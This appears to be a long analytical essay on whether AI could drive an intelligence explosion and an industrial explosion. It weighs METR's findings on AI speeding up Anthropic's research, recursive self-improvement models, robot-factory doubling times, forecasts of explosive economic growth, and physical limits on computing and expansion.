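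According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, objected that the study lacked rigour, or that spending on computing power seemed to drive Anthropic's progress and was growing even faster. METR's finding about training answers only part of the second objection, because a company also uses chips to run experiments and AI agents.

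Staff surveys report much larger gains, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make AI worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Its author thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report for its wording and small sample, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

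The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the average answer in informal polls had risen to about 12 by October. One problem is that AI makes some work so easy that people do things they would otherwise have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Few companies would have paid someone to do that, so counting it as four years of progress is misleading.

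A twelvefold gain in individual work could still be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace. In the formula for bottlenecks in computing power, twelve times as much thinking speeds up research by only 1.8 to 3.5 times for values of ρ between −1 and 0. Anthropic has already run into another bottleneck because people can't review code as quickly as Claude now writes it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In September the company reported in its document for Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. A few weeks later, in the papers for its planned share sale, it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's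 July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, thought after reading the METR report that Anthropic had already met the policy's definition.

### Do the gains compound?

Almost any technology contributes to its own improvement, so what matters for an intelligence explosion is how strong the loop is.

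Suppose that each 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further s per cent, because better AI helps with the research. That further improvement leads to another s × s per cent, and so on. The total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s).

The loop's strength, s, works like k in Fermi's uranium pile. If s is 0.5, the loop doubles the improvement that people and chips would have produced without it. If s is 0.9, it multiplies that improvement by ten. If s reaches 1, the series has no finite total, and AI can keep improving without any more people or chips.

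*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities: the returns to research, the amount by which better AI raises research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms improve AI. If the product is greater than 1, AI progress accelerates by itself. The earlier condition, r > 1, is the special case where the other two quantities equal 1.

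Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is about 9 per cent, or about three-fifths of that threshold, though they think it is getting stronger.

By the formula above, a loop of that strength would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, if the numbers of researchers and chips kept growing as before. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace therefore does not imply that a self-sustaining explosion has begun.

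The estimate of 0.6 could easily be too high or too low. The 9 per cent comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people tend to overstate. But published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. The lowest estimate for the largest models is 2.5-fold. On the logarithmic scale that matters here, tenfold is about two and a half times as fast as 2.5-fold. An error that large in the returns to research could lift 0.6 above 1 or cut it to less than 0.3.

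Money can strengthen the loop too. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and these improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could make AI progress self-sustaining even if better algorithms alone couldn't. They expect these economic loops to be slower.

AI will probably help with some parts of AI research more than others, which could produce temporary spurts. If software already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its speed. Further progress then depends on the parts that AI has not improved. AI may also become much better at tasks with clear scores, such as making code faster, without becoming much better at most other work. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't establish the broader acceleration of science and technology that Clark called a singularity.

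### Naam's case and the replies

Ramez Naam, a futurist who predicted the rapid growth of solar power and batteries, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, and he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

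Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes Naam's argument. He says OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. He also argues that returns are diminishing, so each gain in AI speeds up research less than the last, and faster progress requires exponentially more chips and money. He saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

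The METR report came out about two months later and challenges the last of these reasons. If Naam measured the strength of the loop in the same way as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate puts s between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then eventually raise the pace of progress by only 11 to 25 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent on METR's figures. METR's guess may be too high, but both estimates could also be right. When a company first adopts a tool that makes its researchers twice as productive, progress can speed up immediately and then slow again as ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's results over the next year or two should show whether this is happening.

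Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support Naam's view with an economic argument. They agree that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress takes more resources than the last. They conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with Moore's law, this trend alone does not show that the loop is too weak to cause an explosion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics. In mathematics, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but has since, by his account, solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He thinks a machine can make many easy discoveries in both fields through persistence alone. The comparison is convincing for work such as speeding up code, where a computer can quickly check the answer, but less so for the kind of research that Kirgis and colleagues tested,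 where the agents persisted with poor ideas.

### What forecasters expect

Current forecasts cover several different events, and some are simply trends that their authors have extended.

| Source | Forecast | Date | Condition or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra | AI does tasks that take a person about 100 hours | End of 2026 | She considers this "not unreasonable" |
| Anthropic | AI does tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | The trend in time horizons continues |
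| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Anthropic's ratings keep rising as they have |
| Benjamin Todd | Anthropic's research is close to fully automated | End of 2027 | As above, and only "plausibly" |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that advances the field | March 2028 | A company target |
| Jack Clark | AI can create its own successor with no human involvement | End of 2028 | 60 per cent probability |
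| Ramez Naam | No sudden explosion "anytime soon" | No date | Based on current evidence |

The time-horizon forecasts are close to the existing trend. Doubling every four months from 12 hours in early 2026 gives about 70 hours by the end of the year and 96 hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks, in early 2027. METR would need much longer tasks to check this.

Todd's forecast is less secure because it extends a trend in Anthropic's ratings of its own research. Once a company has automated the easier half of its work, the rest may well take longer to automate. But thezvi reports that some experts' recent forecasts have been too low. Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

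Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports Clark's forecast, which is about what AI will be able to do and would come true even if an AI could build its successor only slowly and at great expense. Cunningham and colleagues stress that even complete automation of AI research need not cause an explosion, so Clark and Naam could both be right. Clark's date is close to 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, although Clark forecasts a narrower ability.

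METR saw no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, and it warned of a significant risk that progress would accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, so it had little confidence in this conclusion.

### The measurement that would decide the matter

Cunningham and colleagues think the most important task is to measure the strength of the loop repeatedly and see whether it is approaching 1. Companies could help by publishing how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for research.

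Even with complete records, it would be hard to tell how much the number of researchers, the supply of chips and the quality of AI have each contributed, because all three have grown together. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argues for studying the question more directly through experiments.

A company could run such an experiment by giving similar research projects the same number of people and chips and randomly assigning each project either last year's AI or the newest. It could compare how much each group improves the company's algorithms, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of AI. If every extra point on the Epoch index raised research productivity by more than about 15 per cent, AI could keep speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. If the figure stayed near 9 per cent, progress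 would still be faster than without AI, but it would slow whenever the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

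## How fast could factories and robots follow?

AI research happens mostly on computers, but a singularity that transforms medicine, energy or housing also needs laboratories, power stations and building sites. In "The Industrial Explosion" (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly automated factories and robots could multiply once AI can do the thinking that people do now. They call the paper a rough research note and ask for feedback, and some of its arithmetic needs reworking.

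### Why physical growth would come later

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take over mental work before manual work, partly because it has more data on mental work to learn from. Office workers produce documents and meeting notes, whereas data on how people handle physical objects are expensive to gather. AI research also involves a narrower range of tasks than the physical economy does.

They expect physical growth to be slower as well. They estimate that robots double in efficiency every one to four years, and AI algorithms in a year or less. A company that has trained an AI system can also run millions of copies on existing chips, but a company with a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make a million of them.

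### From human hands to robot factories

In the first stage of an industrial explosion, people still do the manual work but AI directs it. Workers might carry cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch them and give advice in real time, while other systems reorganized whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that workers would become about twice as productive as AI brought the average worker closer to the best, that better organization would make firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers would double as office staff changed jobs. Multiplied together, these make a 12-fold gain, which they round to 10 and think could come within a few years.

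The three gains probably overlap. The best firms are productive partly because they have better workers and equipment, and advice from an AI can't quickly replace old machines. Most of the world's workers already do manual jobs, so moving office staff into manual work could not double the manual workforce worldwide. Without the extra workers, and with the lowest figures that Davidson and Hadshar cite for the other two gains, output would still grow about 2.5-fold, which would take the world economy 31 years at 3 per cent annual growth.

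In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, and the whole network of mines, factories and power stations can copy itself. Many of the first robots might look like people because most equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect more specialized designs to replace them.

The third stage, nanotechnology, could be faster still, because small things generally take less time to make. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than large animals, partly because they have more surface area relative to their volume and so can absorb material faster.

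### The first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the first robot factories would take to double in number. The first compares what a factory is worth with what it produces:

doubling time = value of physical capital ÷ value added per year.

A factory worth $1 billion that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a second factory in one year. For American manufacturing in 2022, the figures attributed to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis are $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added, so paying for the same amount of capital again would take about two years.

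The figure of $5.4 billion for manufacturing capital must be a mistake for $5.4 trillion. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the whole American capital stock at about $70 trillion. Manufacturing could well hold $5.4 trillion of that, but $5.4 billion would be less than 0.01 per cent of it. The mistake does not affect the ratio.

Davidson and Hadshar then shorten the two years to one or less, because AI managers might make factories two to four times as productive. They leave the cost of some labour out of the calculation, but expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh it.

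The method assumes that all value added could become machinery, but manufacturers also make goods such as cheese and medicines. They also depend on mines, railways and power stations, which would have to double too. The AI Frontiers estimate of about a year avoids this problem by tracing what industries buy from one another. However, its author, Damon Binder, was one of two people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

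The second method is to calculate how soon a robot could pay for its own construction. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average labourer could do $240,000 worth of work a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price assumes a factory that produces robots for many years. If the number of robots is to double quickly, each new factory has to pay for itself quickly too. Suppose that today's price spreads the cost of a factory over ten years, and that a share q of the price goes towards it. If T is the doubling time in years and money is in thousands of dollars, the robot breaks even when

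240T = 100(1 − q) + 100q × (10/T).

If a quarter of the price goes to factories, T is 1.2 years. If half does, T is 1.6 years, and if all of it does, T is still only 2 years. These figures fall within the range of one to two years that Davidson and Hadshar reach by a rougher argument. They then halve their estimate, assuming that half the cost of making a robot goes to human thinking that AI could do instead.

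A robot's earnings, however, don't measure its ability to make more robots. Once millions of robots compete for the same work, each hour of that work will be worth less. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar calculation, with a payback period of under six months, and accept that such returns would last only until the market is saturated.

Their other example shows how much growth depends on reinvestment. Suppose each automated factory can build another every two years, but only three-quarters of the factories do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years. If only a quarter of them build more factories, which is closer to the share of output that countries invest today, doubling takes 6.2 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that countries with authoritarian governments might grow faster because they can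 sustain higher savings.

A first doubling in one year therefore requires nearly everything to go right, including full automation and very heavy reinvestment. Two or three years is easier to defend. Davidson and Hadshar themselves conclude in one passage that the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

### How quickly growth could speed up

If robots become twice as easy to make, the same factories produce twice as many and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper as production grows, so they looked at other industries. Costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in computer hardware, 2 to 10 in energy and 1 to 10 in chemicals. Davidson and Hadshar concluded that the number of robots would probably double 1 to 5 times before the growth rate doubled.

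The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes a year and the improvement is smooth.

| Doublings of the robot stock before the growth rate doubles | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until robots double every month | Growth in the stock by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.8 years | 12 times |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.4 years | 1,700 times |
| 5 | 0.87 | 7.1 years | 250,000 times |

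The true range may be wider than Davidson and Hadshar's. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes that solar power became 20 per cent cheaper with every doubling of production, and that estimates for other industries run from 5 to 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, costs halve after about three doublings, which is in the middle of their range. At 5 per cent, halving costs takes more than 13 doublings, and the Earth would run out of room for robots long before they could double every month.

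A cheaper factory also isn't necessarily quicker to build. Lowering its cost doesn't make the concrete set faster, for example. The table assumes that construction times fall as fast as costs, but the cost data don't show this.

### Are fruit flies a fair comparison?

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the fastest rate at which robots could multiply. At 29 °C, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours. Rats can double in about six weeks. Because both animals have brains and can act on what they sense, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time for robots is days or weeks.

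The comparison with fruit flies shows that complex, moving things can copy themselves quickly. But a fruit fly eats food that other organisms have made and grows at room temperature from a few common elements, while factories and robots need smelted steel and purified silicon. Davidson and Hadshar admit that flies may be too limited to rebuild a modern economy, and MacAskill and Moorhouse add that flies, unlike factories, don't need planning permission.

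The comparison with biology can also understate the maximum speed. Evolution can't accept a short-term loss for a later gain, as engineers can, so there is no reason to think it found the fastest possible design. Biology therefore doesn't set a firm maximum, but it also isn't evidence that steel machines could come close to biological speeds.

Davidson and Hadshar also argue that robots could reach such speeds before they filled the Earth. Five per cent of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, which leaves room for a billionfold increase. If costs halve with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to about nine hours over that increase.

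Humanoid robots are a misleading starting point for counting doublings, because the factories, mines and power stations needed to make them would have to multiply too, and the world already has many of those. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that they left out these other kinds of capital. Five per cent of sunlight is only about 500 times the energy people use now, which would allow nine doublings if energy use rose in step with the whole stock of machines. Over those nine doublings, the doubling time would fall eightfold, to about six weeks.

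### Energy, construction, copper and permits

Present solar panels take roughly a year to generate the energy that went into making them. If a solar-powered factory put all its energy into making more panels, their number would double in about eight months. If half the energy ran mines and robots instead, doubling would take nearly 17 months. This seriously limits early growth, but the limit depends on the design of the panels. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that duckweed, which also runs on sunlight, can double its mass in under 48 hours. Factories could also use nuclear power or gas.

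Construction is slow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, excluding permits, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Even machines that work well can take years to spread. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* describes a company whose robots worked well but were still not everywhere six years later, perhaps because they needed engineering and maintenance and brought in little profit. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but they will take years to replace most ordinary taxis. Robots that could do almost any job would be far more profitable, so investors would have much more reason to hurry.

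Car makers might save time by converting their factories, as they did to build tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a forum version of Todd's argument, suggests that they could make a billion robots a year in under five years. To reach that rate in five years from about 10,000 humanoids a year, production would have to double every 3.6 months, while production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years. Material is less of an obstacle, because a billion robots is about ten times the number of cars made each year, but each would weigh about a tenth as much.

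A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* went further and guessed that production could reach a billion robots within about a year of superintelligence. The difference between one year and five depends on how much a superintelligence could speed up engineering, which nobody has been able to observe. Converted car factories would also provide only a single burst of growth. Further growth would need new factories, which would need machine tools.

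Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages of raw materials would stop growth, because such shortages never have before. People found substitutes, used less or mined more. But they did so while the economy grew by a few per cent a year, and they would have far less time if it doubled every year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider increasing the world's energy use a hundredfold by covering 2 per cent of the oceans with solar panels, which would take 20 billion tonnes of copper. Known and estimated deposits hold about 6.6 billion. By their figures, the continental crust contains 132 trillion tonnes, so 0.015 per cent of that would be enough. (They print 15 per cent, which is a thousand times too high.) But most of this copper is in ordinary rock, and a mine would have to process about 17,000 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Copper would therefore limit the later doublings much more than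 the first few, unless engineers found a replacement.

Governments could also try to block an industrial explosion. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that they would hold out for long, citing England's failure to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled machines, blueprints and skilled workers out of the country despite legal bans. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if a single country waived its permits and grew at full speed, it would soon contain most of the world's industry. The English case shows that knowledge is hard to contain, but a government that wants to block factories on its own territory can easily find them. Regulation therefore seems more likely to determine where an industrial explosion starts than whether it happens at all.

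### When ideas have to wait for equipment

Physical growth also affects how fast AI could speed up science. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a decade, and they calculate how much harder this would be if laboratories and other equipment did not grow. In their model,

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3,

where C is the amount of thinking and P is the amount of physical work and equipment. They chose 0.7 because pay makes up about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. If P stays the same, C has to grow 1/0.7 times as fast to achieve the same growth in research effort, or about 43 per cent faster. Without physical limits, thinking would have to grow by 40 per cent a year to sustain ten times the normal rate of progress. With P fixed, the figure rises to 57 per cent. Getting up to that pace in the first place would take about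 80 times today's amount of thinking, compared with about 22 times without physical limits.

The extra thinking is easy to supply if AI improves as they expect. Even in their conservative scenario, the amount of research done by AI grows fivefold a year once it matches the amount done by humans.

But the formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing equipment. This is the same as assuming, in the formula for bottlenecks in computing power, that ρ is zero, where ρ measures how well one input replaces another. If ρ is −0.4 instead, with the same 70:30 split, unlimited thinking raises research effort only about 20-fold. After MacAskill and Moorhouse's allowance for researchers duplicating one another's work, progress would be at most 9.6 times as fast as before, and it would slow as discoveries became harder. If ρ is −1, the limit would be 2.5 times as fast.

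MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics need little equipment, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that AI could design the remaining experiments much better. People would also build more laboratories if equipment became the bottleneck. These replies make a large acceleration plausible, but the 43 per cent figure is close to a best case.

### Would the whole economy take off?

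In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu defined explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, about ten times the usual rate. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, so even the slower estimates for robot factories would come close to that threshold.

Their main argument is that labour is the one important input that the economy can't produce more of by investing. A company can buy more machines, but it can't manufacture adult workers. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, investment would produce more workers, who would produce more to invest. In one of their models, growth reaches 30 per cent a year, even without new technology, if

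c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7),

where c is the cost of an artificial worker and s is the share of output that the economy saves. They estimate that the computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per worker, so s would have to be at least 20 per cent.

That estimate leaves out robot bodies. Adding a $100,000 robot for every worker raises the required saving to 83 per cent of output, which no country could sustain. If each robot did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume, the figure would be about 34 per cent, which is less than some East Asian countries have saved. The price and working life of robots therefore matter at least as much as the price of chips.

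Erdil and Besiroglu then judge nine objections. The table translates their verdicts, such as "unlikely", into the probabilities that they attach to those words.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% |
| Automation proceeds too slowly | 10–33% |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
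| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Physical limits come too soon | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be between 9 and 57 per cent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are related, because AI good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably help with the others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do most human work arrives.

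They consider slow automation one of the most compelling objections, and they give robots as an example of a technology that could take a long time to develop. They also calculate that if a quarter of all tasks were never automated, and other work was a poor substitute for those tasks, output would grow eightfold and then level off. That growth would count as explosive only if it happened within eight years.

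*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, does too. In the model, people would keep a role in production even with unlimited computing power if one essential physical task were infinitely expensive to automate. That is a very demanding condition, since human bodies already do all these tasks on about 100 watts. If computing power is limited, the task only has to be very expensive to automate, which is much more plausible.

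*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines take over more tasks as data accumulate. Growth stays finite if only data or only machinery increases, but when both increase they reinforce each other, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. Output can't really become infinite, but the model shows that very fast growth could still come later even if machinery and human labour complement each other today, because machines gradually take over the tasks that needed people.

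### What would show that growth feeds itself?

Nothing like this has started yet. The most recent doubling in the number of robots worldwide took six years, and Todd estimated that companies were making perhaps 10,000 humanoids a year. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* examined humanoids, four-legged robots, robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones. It emphasized that even if robots' abilities improved overnight, companies would still need time to build factories and obtain components.

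Robots also need chips and electricity. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, one H100 chip can do about 1.6 times as much computing as a human brain. If each robot needed as much computing as a person, a billion robots would require about 625 million chips, at a cost of $19 trillion at 2023 prices. At about 700 watts each, the chips would use nearly as much electricity as the United States. Robots may need far less computing, and chips are getting cheaper, but building a billion robots a year would also require building chip factories and power stations.

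The hours of human work that go into each new machine, counting everyone from the miners to the people who install it, are a better test of whether an industrial explosion has begun than rapid growth in robot sales. Solar panels have multiplied quickly for decades with human workers and outside investment. If the hours per machine fell by half whenever the number of machines doubled, a fixed number of people could keep production growing exponentially. If they fell by more than half, the growth rate would rise.

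If the working hours needed to build each machine fell by 20 per cent every time the total number of machines doubled, the rate at which solar power has become cheaper, growth would still slow. The same workers would build only 1.25 times as many machines a year after each doubling, so the growth rate would fall by more than a third. To apply the test, statisticians would need to follow the whole supply chain, because a robot maker can cut its own working hours by buying more parts from other companies.

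## Would an advanced civilization grow inward or outward?

If automated factories could multiply, their owners could use the extra matter and energy to make ever smaller, denser and faster computers close to home, or send machines out to collect more matter and energy. Futurists have defended each as the normal course for any advanced civilization, here or around other stars.

### Smart's transcension hypothesis

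John Smart, one of the futurists Yudkowsky placed in the accelerating change school, has made the most detailed case for turning inward. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations move into "inner space", where computing takes less and less room, time, energy and matter. He expects them to end in conditions like those of a black hole. Nielsen classed this idea under virtualization.

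Smart bases his argument on a comparison with embryos. Identical twins differ in many small, unpredictable ways, yet both grow two eyes and reach puberty at about the same age. *Evo Devo Universe?*, an earlier chapter of his, describes living things as a mixture of "divergent" processes, which produce the unpredictable differences, and "convergent" ones, which produce the shared features. Smart thinks the universe is a similar mixture, and that the turn inward is one of its few predictable stages. In his view, a civilization that stayed in ordinary space would be a "developmental failure", which he expects to be very rare.

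Smart sees several advantages in black holes for an advanced civilization. Packing matter tightly shortens the distance signals have to travel. Time also passes more slowly close to a black hole, so a civilization could wait there for what felt like a short time while billions of years passed outside, then merge with others that had done the same. In a 2021 essay, Smart imagined these civilizations comparing what they had learned and perhaps making a new universe. He summed up the trend of history so far as "our destiny is density, and dematerialization".

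Centauri Dreams reports a related argument from the philosopher Clément Vidal, who thinks there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. The observable universe is about 27 powers of ten larger than a metre, while the Planck length, below which known physics stops making sense, is about 35 powers of ten smaller. But this doesn't show that anyone could build things at those small scales, and nobody knows of any material for making machines smaller than an atomic nucleus, which is only 15 powers of ten smaller than a metre.

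The comparison with embryos has a similar gap. An embryo develops reliably because natural selection acted on its ancestors over billions of years. For a universe to develop in the same way, earlier universes would have had to reproduce and pass on their traits. Some cosmologists have proposed this, but nobody has observed it. Smart conceded in 2021 that little science exists to prove or disprove his wider beliefs that advanced networks become more ethical and that machine life is inevitable.

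His historical evidence is better, since computing has become much denser. But growth so far has also been outward. People have spread to every continent and multiplied their use of energy, and companies put their ever denser chips into ever larger data centres.

### Why fast minds might stay at home

Another argument for staying close to home is that long-distance communication would seem very slow to a fast mind. Electronic circuits switch about a million times faster than nerve cells, so a brain copied into such circuits might think a million times faster than a person. It would experience a year every half minute. To such a mind, light would seem to travel at 300 metres a second, a little slower than sound does to us. A reply from a computer on the other side of the world, which now takes about a fifth of a second, would seem to take more than two days. A message to the nearest star and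 back would seem to take about 8.5 million years.

The speed of light would limit even the size of a mind a thousand times faster still. Light travels 3 centimetres in one tick of a 10-gigahertz clock. If all parts of the mind had to work together on a decision, they would have to fit into a space about the size of a desktop computer.

Each increase in thinking speed makes interstellar travel seem slower, while the same resources spent on better computers would bring benefits much sooner. On this reasoning, a civilization that didn't travel to the stars when it thought at human speed would have even less reason to go once it thought faster.

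A fast mind could still be patient. It could pause itself during the journey or run slowly, and it might expect to live so long that the wait would hardly matter. Some goals also don't involve waiting. For example, a machine that wanted to put as many stars as possible to use would send probes even if it never heard from them again.

Building better computers also takes slow physical work. Even if engineers could design and build a new generation of chips in eight hours, a mind running a billion times faster than ours would experience the wait as nearly a million years. The wait for a starship would be much longer, but impatience is a reason against miniaturization too.

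Fast thinking would also make it harder for a whole civilization to agree to stay at home. Before the telegraph, news took months to cross a continent, and communities drifted apart in language and custom. Minds that thought so fast that a message across the planet seemed to take days or years might likewise split into thousands of separate cultures. Most might well prefer to stay close to their computers and neighbours, but the more cultures there were, the more likely at least one would leave.

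### How much can one kilogram compute?

Turning inward can continue only while computers have room to improve. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how much room physics allows. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly anything can change from one distinct state to another, and the limit depends on its energy:

maximum operations per second = 4E/h,

where E is the energy in joules and h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34. If a computer could use all the energy in one kilogram of matter, E would be mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Lloyd rounded this to 10^51.

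He started from an ordinary computer of the time, which did about 10^10 operations a second. The limit is 10^41 times higher, or about 136 doublings. If computing per kilogram doubled every 21 months, as computing per dollar has done recently, it would reach the limit in about 240 years.

A computer that reached Lloyd's physical limit would be impractical, because turning a kilogram of matter into energy would make it a thermonuclear explosion. Lloyd estimated that ordinary solid matter might reach 10^40 operations a second. That is about 100 doublings from 10^10 operations a second, which would take 175 years at one doubling every 21 months.

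Heat would probably stop progress long before that. A computer at room temperature must release at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat for each bit of information it erases. If each of those 10^40 operations erased a bit, the kilogram would give off about 240 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. All the energy people use today would be enough for about 7 × 10^33 erasures a second, less than a millionth of what this kilogram could otherwise do. Engineers could in principle avoid most of the heat with reversible computers, which keep enough information to run every step backwards, but even these would have to erase some information whenever they corrected an error.

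A civilization that turned inward would therefore still want more energy, and it would still need matter even if it became a black hole. Lloyd's formula contains energy but not size, so compressing a kilogram of matter doesn't increase the number of operations it can do. Compression does let the parts exchange signals faster, which helps with problems that require many steps in sequence. But a civilization already at the limit would need twice as much mass to do twice as much computing, and nearly all the mass within its reach would be outside it.

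### Why a few expanders would be enough

Expansion can happen even if few groups want more matter and energy. Suppose only one group in a million leaves home, and its resources double every century while everyone else's stay the same. After 20 doublings, or 2,000 years, it has as much as all the others combined. Those who stay can keep their way of life, but they have no influence over who fills the space they left empty.

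Selection would also favour expansion. Everyone living around a distant star would be descended from, or built by, someone who chose to travel, and might well inherit that inclination.

Smart could answer that the travellers' descendants would turn inward too. Expansion would then die out if each settlement founded, on average, fewer than one new settlement before turning inward, just as the chain reaction in Fermi's uranium pile would die out if k stayed below one. With an average above one, settlements would keep spreading outward and leave inward-looking civilizations behind them. Smart expects every civilization to turn inward but gives no estimate of how many colonies it would found first.

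A single power that controlled everyone could also prevent expansion by forbidding anyone to leave. It would have to enforce the ban for as long as the civilization lasted, since one successful escape would be enough to start expansion.

### The speed of light slows expansion

The main difficulty for the view that civilizations would expand outward is the cube rule behind Becker's critique of endless growth. A civilization spreading at a constant speed fills a volume proportional to the cube of the time since it began, so even at the speed of light its annual growth rate is only 3/t after t years. That rate drops below 2 per cent after 150 years, which is slower than the growth in world energy use since the 1960s. Slower ships would fill a smaller volume, but it would grow at the same rate after the same number of years.

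Even cubic growth is an optimistic assumption, because the Galaxy is flat. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, models it as a disc about 1,000 light years thick. A civilization near the middle of the disc, expanding at the speed of light, would reach the top and bottom after 500 years and could then find new stars only sideways. Its growth rate would then approach 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began, or about 0.1 per cent a year after 2,000 years.

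Outward and inward growth both have limits, though how they compare depends on what one measures. Growing from today's energy use to the Sun's entire output takes 44 doublings. Bostrom's 6 × 10^18 reachable stars would add another 62, if they were all about as bright as the Sun. The total is 106 doublings of energy, compared with 100 to 136 doublings of computing per kilogram. A civilization that did both could add the two together. At two years each, even about 240 doublings would take less than 500 years, but the speed of light would make that pace impossible long before then.

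The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman proposed a still more general limit in 2004. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant matter permanently out of reach. They calculated that any one civilization could therefore process only about 10^120 bits of information in its entire future, however it arranged its computers. Getting from 1 to 10^120 takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at the rate usually associated with Moore's law, one doubling every 18 months.

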